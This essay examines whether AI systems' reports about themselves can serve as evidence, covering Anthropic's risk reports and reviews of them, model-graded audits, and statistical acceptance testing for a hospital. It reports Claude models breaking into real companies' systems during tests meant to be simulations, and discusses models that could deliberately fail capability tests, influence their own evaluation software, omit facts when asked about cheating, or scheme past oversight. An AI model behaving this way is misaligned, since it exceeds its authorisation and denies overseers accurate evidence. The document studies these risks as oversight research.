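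Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview bases its rating on whether the model would attempt a seriously harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed. For the first question, Anthropic uses an audit of the model's behaviour, trial use by staff, monitoring of training, experience with earlier models, and tests of whether the model can act covertly. For the second, it looks at how well its monitoring and security would catch an attempt.

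A model can supply this kind of evidence by answering questions about itself, grading transcripts from models in its own family, or building and repairing the tests, and each use can go wrong in a different way.

### Asking the model about itself

In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), Claude reviews the section on misalignment, the risk that models act against their makers' intentions. That section mainly covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and the reviewer was an instance of Mythos 5.

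According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, then asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review, which took 24 minutes, opened with a note on the conflict of interest and described the section as candid and largely faithful.

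The review also made three criticisms. One part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also completely redacted an incident that the review considered among the most informative about the model's alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

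The favourable verdict adds little, because a model with hidden aims would probably also call the report candid. The criticisms are worth more, mainly because they gave Anthropic's staff leads they could check against the company's records. The review also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about raising the risk rating, which outsiders could not otherwise have known.

Anthropic seems to have treated Claude's review as secondary evidence. Its report supports the overall rating with eight numbered claims, and the review comes after that rating. Relying more heavily on the review would be risky because a model may leave out what matters most, as models sometimes did when AISI asked them about cheating.

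### Grading transcripts from the same family

Companies rely much more heavily on models to read transcripts and records than on what models say about their own reliability. Anthropic's system cards describe an automated audit in which one Claude model plays the user and sets up situations that might provoke misconduct, while another scores the resulting transcripts. The company also uses Claude to search records of past work.

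Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, one person would need about 77 years of full-time work to read them.

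The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four is a small number. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also similar, since the same partner built all the tests they came from, so finding them is weaker evidence that the search would catch incidents of a different kind.

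Anthropic ran a similar search after its safeguards against biological weapons failed. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block dangerous answers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's responses. About 50,000 people generated 133 million exchanges in that time. Claude Sonnet 5 screened every human message and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

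Reading flagged transcripts reveals false alarms, but not what the model missed. People could read a random sample of the rest, though this works badly for rare events. If they read 3,000 exchanges and found nothing, they could rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, which would still allow up to 133,000 bad exchanges among 133 million. A better check is to plant known cases and count how many the model finds. Anthropic ran a similar test on the system that monitors training, measuring how many known cases it caught.

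Anthropic's February report did not consider whether these platforms were a source of risk. The company has since raised its rating of the risk the models posed in February from "very low" to "low". No grader could have prevented that mistake, because nobody had asked one to check the platforms.

### Do models favour their own work?

A model may also be biased when it grades another model from its own family. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared how models and people chose between chatbot answers. GPT-4 chose its own answers about 10 percentage points more often than people chose them, and an early Claude model did so 25 points more often, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers thought they had too little data to be sure of a bias. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2025) found clearer evidence using more than 5,000 answers rated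 by people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified, and also favoured other models from their own families.

Models may favour their own text partly because they recognise it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng trained models to get better at recognising their own text. The better a model recognised its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text.

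Some of this preference is justified, because a strong model's answers often are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated justified from unjustified preference by using questions with known answers. Stronger models were generally more accurate judges, but when they got a question wrong, they were more likely than weaker models to prefer their own wrong answer. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this tendency. Models don't always prefer their own work, since Kaddour and colleagues found that Gemini rated GPT's patches above its own.

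These studies used older models and mostly measured preferences between answers, whereas an audit checks things like whether the model deceived its user. The more serious danger in an audit is that the grader and the graded model share a blind spot. If both learned in training to treat skipping a file as trivial, the grader may not flag a report that falsely claims a full review.

Suppose a new model misbehaves in 200 of 10,000 test transcripts, and 50 of those cases come from a habit that its whole family shares. The table shows how many cases different graders would catch, assuming that their other errors are independent. (The numbers are invented.)

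| Graders | Ordinary cases caught (of 150) | Shared-habit cases caught (of 50) | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from the same family | 120 | 0 | 60% |
| Two from the same family | 144 | 0 | 72% |
| One from the same family and a weaker one from another family | 138 | 30 | 84% |

The outside grader catches only 60% of each kind of case, while the family grader catches 80% of ordinary cases, but adding the outside grader catches more cases than adding a second family grader would. Staff who read only what the family graders flagged would never see the shared habit. A hospital could do the same cheaply by having a model from a different company check a sample of its supplier's grading and a pharmacist settle any disagreements.

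### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude lead?

Anthropic also uses its models' ratings to measure how much of its research AI has taken over, which matters for release decisions because automated research is one of the risks it tracks. In September 2026 it used ratings from Claude models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of complaints about the company that includes the figure.

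If Claude models overrate Claude's contribution, the true figure is lower than 26%. That would be overclaiming in a sales brochure, but in a risk assessment it would be the safer error, because it would make the company take precautions earlier. A buyer should therefore worry about an overestimate, and a safety reviewer should worry more about an underestimate.

Asking people instead also has problems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* (2026) cites research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used. METR later used internal data to make its own assessment, which found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that the use of AI caused most of the acceleration. This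 supports the claim that Claude's contribution is large, but it doesn't verify the 26%, because the rate of progress and the share of work that Claude leads are different quantities.

### Building and repairing the tests

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had used the model extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company warned that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the system that measures its abilities. Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk for Opus 4.6, but said the question would need more thought as models became more capable.

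A well-intentioned repair to test software can change the result. Suppose a test has 100 dangerous tasks, and the company will add safeguards if the model solves at least half. The software crashes on 10 tasks, and the model solves 48 of the other 90. If the repaired software leaves out the crashed tasks, the score is 53% and the company adds safeguards. If it counts them as failures, the score is 48% and the company doesn't. Either choice might look sensible to a busy engineer who reads only a summary of the repair.

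The engineer could catch this by running the repaired test on an older model whose score is already known, and on a set of correct solutions that should all pass. Neither check requires trusting the model that made the repair. But both take time, and Anthropic mentions time pressure in its warning.

Having a model write its own test questions creates a different problem, because it can't write a question about a fact it doesn't know. If the hospital's supplier had its model write 1,000 questions about drug interactions, the questions would tend to miss interactions the model had never learned, and the model could get a perfect score without knowing them. The hospital avoids this by drawing questions from its own records.

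Leaks from tests into training can also teach later models to do well on the tests without behaving better elsewhere. The review by Mythos 5 reported such leaks. Anthropic also acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during the development of Mythos Preview. It did not consider them a significant safety risk for that model, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic merged into its main software, so keeping Claude out of the testing process entirely would now be difficult.

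### What outside reviewers concluded

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments and has tended to accept the rating but fault the argument for it. In its review of the February report, METR (2026) judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion about automated research. One objection was that the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research well before fully automating it.

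By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but the break-ins during security tests had made it less certain. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good.

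The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, the low risk rating will become harder to defend as models improve, because the models' growing ability removes the main reason for it.

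Mowshowitz (2026) raises a related objection in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic did not notice the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through old records, even though it argues that it would notice if its models were behaving very badly because it monitors their transcripts.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had seen extensive internal data for this review, whereas the October reviewers had worked only from the internal version of the risk report.

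Google DeepMind's safety case on *scheming*, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it, has also had an outside review. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind used five tests of whether a model could get around oversight and eleven tests of whether it could reason about its own situation. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. The models they tested showed no concerning level of either ability.

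In April 2026, outside reviewers examined this argument using Assurance 2.0, a method that breaks a safety argument into claims and looks for doubts that could defeat each one. They found substantial new concerns about what the case covers and whether it can support a decision. They also warned that developers who write their own safety cases are prone to confirmation bias and have conflicting incentives. They recommended that companies give reviewers more of the information they need.

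A safety case based on inability depends indirectly on the model's behaviour, because a model that cannot get around oversight gets the same score as one that deliberately fails the test. Failure is evidence of inability only if there is a separate reason to think the model tried. Pharmacists marking drug-interaction answers rarely face this problem, because the supplier wants the system to do well at what the hospital is testing.

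### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October six METR staff began receiving company computers, desks, and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. It could have vetoed publication of the October review, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions.

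*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the comparison with banking fails because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and too close to the companies. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

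METR's published conclusions count against the strongest version of this criticism, since an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic is unlikely to have called its report far from adequate. But METR still has no power to stop a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance structure, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but it had not done so when the August report appeared.

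Redactions limit how far others can check an outside review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence missing. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the full report, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

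Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders should not have to trust an evaluator's judgement in this way. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks AI companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that the industry will probably need technical standards enforced on every company. Such standards would require much more public evidence about what companies do and how well it works. Publishing this evidence would let other scientists judge the evaluators, and make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

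## Can a self-report be accepted as a tested function of the product?

Unlike an AI company's outside evaluators, a hospital can make a system's self-reports a contract requirement and test them like any other function. Engineers already do this with equipment that reports on itself.

### Built-in test in military equipment

Much military equipment has a *built-in test*, hardware or software that checks the equipment for faults and reports the result. For example, a radio might send a known signal through its own amplifier at start-up and light a warning lamp if the output is wrong. The US Department of Defense standard *Testability Program for Electronic Systems and Equipments* treats built-in test as part of the design. Managers must set requirements for it early and measure the results.

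Such a requirement needs at least two numbers, the share of faults the test must detect and the number of false alarms it may raise. Both are needed because a warning lamp that is always lit detects every fault, and one with no bulb never raises a false alarm.

The *F-35 JSF* chapter of DOT&E's annual report for 2014 compares the fighter's self-diagnosis with its requirements.

| | Required | May 2013 | May 2014 |
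|---|---|---|---|
| Mission-critical failures that the system is able to detect | 98% | 74% | 81% |
| Detectable failures that it correctly detects | 98% | 73% | 81% |
| Electronic faults traced to a single replaceable part | 90% | 77% | 72% |
| Flight hours between false alarms | 50 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Flight hours between safety-critical false alarms | 450 | 69 | 170 |

If the 81% detection rate also held for mission-critical failures, the system caught about 66% of them (0.81 × 0.81) in 2014, while the requirements imply 96%. False alarms occurred every 14 minutes of flight on average, more than 200 times as often as the requirement allowed.

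The requirements were for a mature fleet with 200,000 flight hours, and the F-35 was still far from that in 2014. Meanwhile, maintenance crews ran extra manual tests, added inspections and relied on the contractor's staff, which took more working hours and reduced the number of flights. But the crews and their commanders knew how far to trust the aircraft's reports, because someone had set a standard and published the results.

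### Integrity monitoring in satellite navigation

Aviation offers a closer parallel to "95% sure". An aircraft's satellite navigation receiver calculates a position and a *protection level*, which is a bound on how far that position may be from the true one. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) explains that nobody on board can know the true error during a flight, so the decision to use the system has to depend on this bound.

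For each kind of operation, aviation rules set an *alert limit*, the largest position error acceptable without a warning. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the receiver must warn the crew. ESA's *Aircraft integrity* (2020) describes the protection level and alert limit as inner and outer circles around the aircraft, with an alarm when the inner circle grows to meet the outer one.

*Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on how receivers check their own measurements, gives alert limits of 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally for one type of landing approach. If the receiver's vertical protection level is 20 metres, the crew can continue. If a poor arrangement of satellites raises it to 40 metres, the receiver must warn them, even if its altitude is only 2 metres out. The chance that the true error exceeds a limit and the crew gets no warning within six seconds must be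 no more than 2 in 10 million per approach.

Accuracy is a separate requirement. For the same approach, the vertical error must be below 4 metres 95% of the time. A receiver could meet that standard and still be dangerous if the other 5% included large errors with no warning. A limit on how often the service may be interrupted also prevents a maker from meeting the safety requirement by having the receiver raise constant alarms.

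Testers check the stated bounds by comparing them with true positions. A *Stanford diagram* plots the true error on the horizontal axis and the protection level, which is the receiver's bound, on the vertical axis. A point below the diagonal means the error exceeded the bound. Navipedia distinguishes misleading cases, in which the error exceeds the bound but stays within the alert limit, from hazardous ones, in which the error also exceeds the alert limit and the receiver gives no warning. The hospital's equivalent of a hazardous case is a wrong answer marked "99%", which could reach a patient unchecked.

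Pilots can rely on a receiver's report about itself because regulators set a limit on how often that report may be wrong, and people, rather than the receiver itself, verified that it stays within that limit. An AI system's stated confidence could be accepted on the same basis if it passed its own test.

However, the hospital can't support a limit as strict as aviation's. Supporting a limit of 2 in 10 million by counting alone would take about 15 million error-free approaches. Engineers avoid this by combining data with a model of how, and how often, satellites fail, and *Advanced RAIM* calls determining the figures in that model the most critical part of the method. Nobody has a comparable model of how language models fail, so a hospital has to count errors and accept a much looser limit.

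### A sample requirement and its test

The hospital's contract could say:

*Among answers given with at least 95% confidence, no more than 1% may be wrong in operating conditions.*

This requirement is stricter than calibration. If a perfectly calibrated system gave all these answers 95% confidence, 5% of them would be wrong and the product would fail. The figure on the screen separates answers the pharmacist may use without checking from those she must check. Given her costs, she can accept up to 2% of unchecked answers being wrong, so a 1% limit leaves some margin.

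If the true error rate is exactly 1%, the chance that *n* independent answers are all right is 0.99 to the power *n*. This is 5.004% for 298 answers and 4.95% for 299. A product with an error rate above 1% would therefore have less than a 5% chance of getting 299 cases right in a row. If the hospital's product gets all 299 right, the committee can reject an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

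A test that allows no errors will often fail good products. The table shows how a longer test that allows a few errors fails fewer of them while giving the hospital the same protection.

| Errors allowed | Marked answers needed | Chance that a product with a true error rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The committee has to choose a row before testing starts. If it planned for 299 answers, found one error and then extended the test to 473, a bad product would have two chances to pass.

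Only answers the system gives with at least 95% confidence count towards the 299. If 60% of its answers reach that level, the hospital needs about 500 questions. The questions must also be independent. Asking about each of 30 drug pairs in ten different wordings would produce 300 answers, but if the system treats all ten wordings alike, those answers amount to only 30 cases. With no errors in 30 cases, the hospital can rule out only error rates above about 9.5%.

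The committee must also fix the confidence threshold before it sees the results. Otherwise, if the most confident wrong answer had 96% confidence, the committee could set the threshold at 97% and report that every answer above it was right. Choosing the threshold this way guarantees that result for this sample, so the result is little evidence of how the product will perform on the next one.

If the committee doesn't know which threshold to use, it can choose one on a first set of questions and test it on a second. It could also test five thresholds on the same set, with a stricter standard for each. If each of the five tests has a 5% chance of passing a bad threshold, the chance that at least one does so can be as high as 25%. Reducing each test's chance to 1% keeps the total to at most 5%, but each threshold then needs 459 error-free answers instead of 299.

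### Selective operation

Once the committee has a tested threshold, the hospital can use it for selective operation. The *coverage* is the share of questions the system handles alone, and the *risk* is its error rate on those questions. The table shows invented results for 1,000 questions, of which the system gets 900 right. A manual check costs $4 and a wrong answer costs $200, as before. The last column assumes that pharmacists catch every error in the cases they receive, though real pharmacists may miss some.

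| Confidence needed | Answers used unchecked | Errors among them | Risk | Sent to a pharmacist | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 0 | $20,000 |
| 70% | 880 | 44 | 5.0% | 120 | $9,280 |
| 90% | 750 | 15 | 2.0% | 250 | $4,000 |
| 95% | 600 | 5 | 0.8% | 400 | $2,600 |
| 99% | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 600 | $2,800 |

As the threshold rises, fewer errors get through and the pharmacists have more answers to check. Checking all 1,000 answers by hand would cost $4,000, so a threshold of 90% saves nothing. A threshold of 95% is the cheapest, and raising it to 99% costs $800 in extra checks to avoid $600 in errors.

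A rival product could also get 900 answers right but state confidence levels unrelated to whether its answers are right. Its risk would be 10% at every threshold. If the hospital used the 600 answers with the highest confidence, about 60 would be wrong, and the total cost would be $13,600. The hospital would do better to check everything. Raising the threshold would reduce this product's errors only by reducing the number of answers it gives.

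The table also shows that an observed error rate below 1% is not enough to establish that the product meets the 1% requirement. Five errors in 600 answers is a rate of 0.8%, but a product with a true error rate of about 1.7% would make five or fewer errors 5% of the time. To support the 1% limit with five errors, the hospital would need about 1,050 marked answers.

As with the warranty, the contract should also set a minimum coverage, so that a product can't pass by rarely giving high confidence.

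### Conformal methods

*Conformal methods* turn a model's scores into a guarantee about errors, even if the scores are badly calibrated. Suppose the system gives a probability to each possible grade of a drug interaction (none, mild, moderate or severe), and the hospital wants a list of grades that includes the right one 90% of the time.

1. Pharmacists establish the right grade for 99 past questions.
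2. For each question, the hospital takes the probability that the system gave to the right grade and subtracts it from 1. If the right grade had 70%, the score is 0.30.
3. It sorts the 99 scores and finds the 90th smallest. Suppose this is 0.80.
4. For a new question, the software keeps every grade whose score would be 0.80 or less, which means every grade with a probability of at least 20%.
5. If only one grade remains, the system gives it as the answer. If several remain, a pharmacist decides.

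The guarantee depends on the new question coming from the same source as the other 99. If it does, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case, the list includes the right grade. A model with poor scores will produce longer lists and send more questions to the pharmacist, but the 90% guarantee still holds.

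This guarantee is an average over all questions, including those the system does not answer on its own. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 lists contain a single grade, and 90 of those are wrong. The other 400 contain several grades, and 10 of those leave out the right one. The lists include the right grade 90% of the time, as guaranteed, but 15% of the single-grade lists, which are the answers the system gives on its own, are wrong. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that safe use requires controlling the error rate among accepted answers.

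Like calibration, the guarantee depends on the mixture of cases. If lists include the right grade for 72% of patients with kidney disease and 92% of others, and one patient in ten has kidney disease, the overall rate is 90%. If a new kidney ward raises that share to half, the rate falls to 82% without warning.

The hospital can calibrate separately for each important group, but each group then needs its own marked questions. It could also monitor whether new questions resemble the old ones. Canal and colleagues describe scores that estimate how likely an input is to come from outside the training data, but warn that these scores are generally not well defined without assumptions about how the inputs might change.

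### Results on medical questions

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, applied a related method that directly controls the error rate among accepted answers. They tested it on a medical question-answering system built on small language models with 8 billion parameters. The system produces eight answers to each question. If these disagree, it searches medical texts for evidence and tries again, for up to eight rounds.

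The main model, Qwen3-8B, gave the same answer all eight times on 59% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Of those 746 unanimous answers, 100 were wrong. On a harder set for specialists, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Agreement can't separate right from wrong among unanimous answers, because they all have the same agreement score. Stated confidence separated them only a little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.599.

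The researchers therefore looked for evidence other than the vote. They measured whether the eight written explanations supported one another, then had the system search for documents that contradicted its answer and answer again. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of the cases where it had been wrong and in 3.3% to 5.5% of those where it had been right. On MedQA, telling the model to play devil's advocate without giving it any documents changed none of the 746 results, so the documents seem to have caused the changes. Combining the two measures raised AUROC to 0.685.

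They chose thresholds using the same binomial calculation that gives 299 cases, corrected for trying several thresholds. They did this separately for questions on which the system agreed immediately and those on which it agreed only after debate, and referred every question on which it never agreed. With a limit of 15% errors, the method accepted 55.3% of the unanimous answers, or about 32% of all MedQA questions. Of the accepted answers, 9.0% were wrong.

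This is a real but modest gain. Accepting every unanimous answer would have given an error rate of 13.4%. The method cut that by about a third and referred 45% of those questions. With more questions for calibration, it could also meet a 10% limit, but it accepted only 21.9% of the unanimous answers at that limit. A hospital that needs an error rate of 1% could not use this system, though larger models would start with fewer errors.

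The study also shows how the guarantees fail when the groups are too broad. A standard method with a single threshold for all MedQA questions had a target error rate of 10% but produced 15.7%. When the researchers pooled calibration questions from two different medical exams, they could not certify any threshold for the unanimous answers. They conclude that a hospital would have to calibrate on its own cases and recalibrate whenever the mix of cases changed.

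In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction to study medical language models and found that neither greater size nor training to follow instructions consistently improved their ability to abstain. Removing key details from a question affected the models' uncertainty much less than giving them the option to abstain. The hospital should therefore test the system with questions that omit a dose or kidney test result, to see whether its confidence falls when it lacks information a pharmacist would ask for.

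### Where the comparison with equipment weakens

A navigation receiver reports one quantity, and a surveyor can measure its error in metres. An AI system may have to answer questions such as "What should we change in this patient's medication?", which have several acceptable answers and many partly right ones. Wang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using only multiple-choice questions.

O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, advises military testers to define success for each task. Success might be a correct answer, an answer that satisfies a panel of experts, or an appropriate "I don't know". She also suggests asking questions whose answers are missing from the system's documents. The hospital could limit the 1% requirement to questions with a checkable answer and send open-ended ones to a pharmacist, regardless of the system's stated confidence.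 If the hospital later wants to include open-ended questions, two pharmacists should mark the same sample separately. If they disagree on 5% of the answers, the hospital can't verify a 1% error rate until it has clearer marking rules.

Errors that share a cause are a problem for satellite navigation too. *Advanced RAIM* gives the example of two measurements of the same position, each normally accurate to within a unit or two. Measurements of 0 and 10 reveal a fault, but if both have the same fault, they agree and the check misses it. Russia's GLONASS system has twice had faults across many satellites. Aviation engineers can use satellites from separately run systems, and they treat simultaneous faults across those systems as too unlikely to matter.

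A hospital can't assume that language models from different companies fail independently, since they learn from much of the same text. It needs to check a sample of confident answers against a source outside the models, such as the current drug reference or a pharmacist's judgement. When staff find an error in the sample, they should look for its cause. An outdated document might have caused hundreds of wrong answers, and the hospital can find them only if its records show which documents each answer relied on.

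A third difference is that suppliers often change AI products after acceptance. O'Brien warns that small changes to a system can noticeably alter its performance. She recommends keeping the system fixed during a test and repeating the test as the system changes. For the hospital, a new model, new standing instructions, a different collection of documents or a new way of asking for confidence should each trigger a retest of the 1% requirement on fresh questions. At two minutes an answer, marking 299 answers would take two pharmacists about 20 hours between them. The hospital can also run an old set of questions on both versions and read the answers that differ, which often shows what the change affected.

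Between updates, the mix of questions may shift, or the supplier may change something without saying so. A weekly audit would help catch both. Suppose pharmacists mark 100 randomly chosen answers given with at least 95% confidence, and the hospital suspends unchecked use if four or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 1%, this rule would cause a false alarm about once a year. If the rate rises to 5%, the audit has a 74% chance of detecting it in the first week and a 93% chance within two weeks. Suspending use after two errors would catch problems sooner, but would cause a false alarm roughly every four weeks.

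Finally, the 299-case test assumes that nobody chooses questions to get a particular result. A doctor who wants approval for a prescription might reword the question until the system answers "safe together, 95% sure". If each wording has a 5% chance of producing a wrong answer with high confidence, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. The software can make this harder by recording every attempt and sending the case to a pharmacist if the answers conflict.

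Random samples of ordinary questions contain few deliberate attempts like this, so the hospital has to test for them separately. O'Brien suggests prompts that contain false assumptions or request forbidden information, follow-up challenges such as "Are you sure?", and pairs of prompts that differ only in a typing error. The testers should report these results separately from the 1% figure, because the error rate under attack depends on how hard the attacker tries. When staff find a new trick in the hospital's records, the testers can add it to the set and run it against every later version.

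## Can self-reports reduce the amount of independent testing?

Pharmacists' time limits how much the hospital can test. Marking 1,000 answers takes two pharmacists a combined total of about 67 hours, while the system can state its confidence in 10,000 answers with almost no extra work. The committee would like to use these confidence figures in place of some of the marking. Statistical methods can do this without requiring anyone to trust the system's confidence. How much marking they save depends on how closely the confidence tracks whether answers are right.

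### Why average confidence can't replace marking

The simplest shortcut is to average the system's stated confidence and use the result as an estimate of its accuracy. For the ten answers in the first section's table, this gives 85%, but only 60% were right. Real gaps can be much larger. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that the main models tested got 16% to 29% right on a hard exam with ten options per question, and that their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

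Collecting more confidence figures only makes the wrong average more precise. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o label texts for politeness, political leaning and views on global warming, then used the labels to estimate five quantities. They calculated intervals that should have contained the right value 90% of the time. When they treated the model's labels as human labels, the intervals for four of the five quantities contained it only 0%, 2%, 52% and 69% of the time. In the 0% case, the estimate pointed in the wrong direction, although the model agreed with people more closely on that task than on the others.

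### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a way to combine many cheap predictions with a few checked cases. The hospital could use it to estimate the system's accuracy as follows (the numbers are invented):

1. The system answers 10,400 real questions and states its confidence in each answer.
2. The hospital picks 400 of the answers at random, and pharmacists mark them.
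3. The hospital averages the stated confidence on the other 10,000 answers, which comes to 93%.
4. For each marked answer, it subtracts the confidence from the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and averages the differences. In the sample, 84% of answers were right and the average confidence was 92%, so the average difference is −8 points.
5. It adds the two averages to get 93% − 8% = 85%.

The marked answers alone would have given an estimate of 84%. The method gives a slightly higher figure because the system was a little less confident on the sample than on the rest, which suggests the sample happened to be slightly harder.

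Uniform overconfidence doesn't change the estimate. If the supplier added 5 points to every confidence figure, the average in step 3 would rise to 98% and the difference in step 4 would become −13 points, so the estimate would still be 85%. The supplier therefore gains nothing by exaggerating, though it would under a rule that approved systems for reporting high confidence. The estimate would be right on average even if the system chose its figures at random. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions leave the estimate valid but no more precise.

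However, poor predictions can increase the amount of marking needed. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) points out that the basic method is sometimes less precise than using the marked answers alone. With many unmarked answers, this happens when the variance of the confidence is more than twice its covariance with the outcome, so the confidence varies a lot but is a poor guide to which answers are right. Suppose 85% of answers are right, the confidence has a standard deviation of 20 points, and its correlation with being right is only 0.1. The hospital would then have to mark about 20% more answers for the same precision than if it had ignored the confidence.

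*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solved this problem by multiplying the predictions by a weight. A weight of 0 removes the predictions from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the basic method. With many unmarked answers, the best weight is the covariance between confidence and outcome divided by the variance of the confidence, which is about 0.18 in this example. With the best weight and a large enough sample, the method is never less precise than using the marked answers alone.

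### How much marking does it save?

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out how many checked cases the weighted method needs. If *r* is the correlation between prediction and outcome, and there are many unchecked cases, then

checked cases needed with predictions ≈ (1 − *r*²) × checked cases needed without them

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of marked answers needed by 25%, from 1,000 to 750. A correlation of 0.1 reduces it by only 1%. This saves pharmacists about 17 hours in the first case and 40 minutes in the second.

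Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derived the same formula for comparing two translation systems. The relevant correlation in a comparison is between the difference in the systems' scores and the difference in their quality. If the hospital is comparing two products, it needs to know whether the product that is more confident on a given question is also more likely to be right.

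Squaring the correlation removes its sign, so even a system that is more confident when it is wrong can reduce the amount of marking. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation of −0.14 in the test on a teenager's answers would reduce marking by 2%.

A system can be right fairly often and still do little to reduce independent testing. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) had GPT-5.2 predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. It agreed with them 68% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.18, which reduces the testing needed by about 3%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that when every case gets the same prediction, the method returns the ordinary estimate, so a product that marks every answer "90% sure" would not reduce testing.

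Most studies of self-reports give an AUROC instead of a correlation. The table converts AUROC to correlation, assuming that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for successes and failures. It also assumes that there are many unchecked cases and that the self-reports are given the best weight.

| AUROC | Saving if 30% of cases succeed | Saving if 90% succeed | Saving if 99% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
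| 0.55 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 0.64 | 5% | 2% | 0.3% |
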